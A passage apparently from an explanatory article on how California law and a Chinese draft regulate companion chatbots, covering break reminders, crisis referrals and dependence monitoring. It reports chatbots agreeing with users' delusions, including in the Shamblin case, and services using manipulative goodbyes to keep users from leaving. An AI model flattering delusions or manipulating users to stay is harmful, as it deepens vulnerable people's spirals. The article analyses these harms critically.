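The required message would also do little against delusions that it doesn't contradict, of which there are many. Jonathan Gavalas, for example, allegedly thought that his wife was a conscious AI. A notice that the chatbot tends to agree with its users would address the problem more directly, but simulations by Chandra and colleagues suggest that it would not be enough by itself.

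Advice to take a break has a better rationale, because a few hours away from the screen could give someone time to sleep or talk to a friend, either of which may interrupt a spiral. But if they then reopen the same chat, the model's input will again contain everything the model had endorsed. Researchers have not yet tested whether reminders get heavy users to stop, or how those users fare afterwards. California requires break reminders only for users known to be minors, so the requirement would not cover adults such as Brooks and Shamblin.

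The crisis protocols respond to what a user writes, so they can take effect at any point in a conversation. But a referral can satisfy a rule even if the rest of the conversation is unsafe, as it was on Shamblin's last night. California will require companies to report how many referrals they make, and that total would include the one Shamblin received. Neither American law requires a protocol for delusions that do not involve suicide or self-harm.

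China's draft goes further by requiring companies to watch for emotional dependence and to bring in a person during a crisis. This raises the same problems of staffing, privacy and abusive parents as OpenAI's alerts. Another provision, which is much easier to carry out, forbids services from obstructing users who want to leave and requires them to stop when asked. This would prohibit the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and his co-authors measured.
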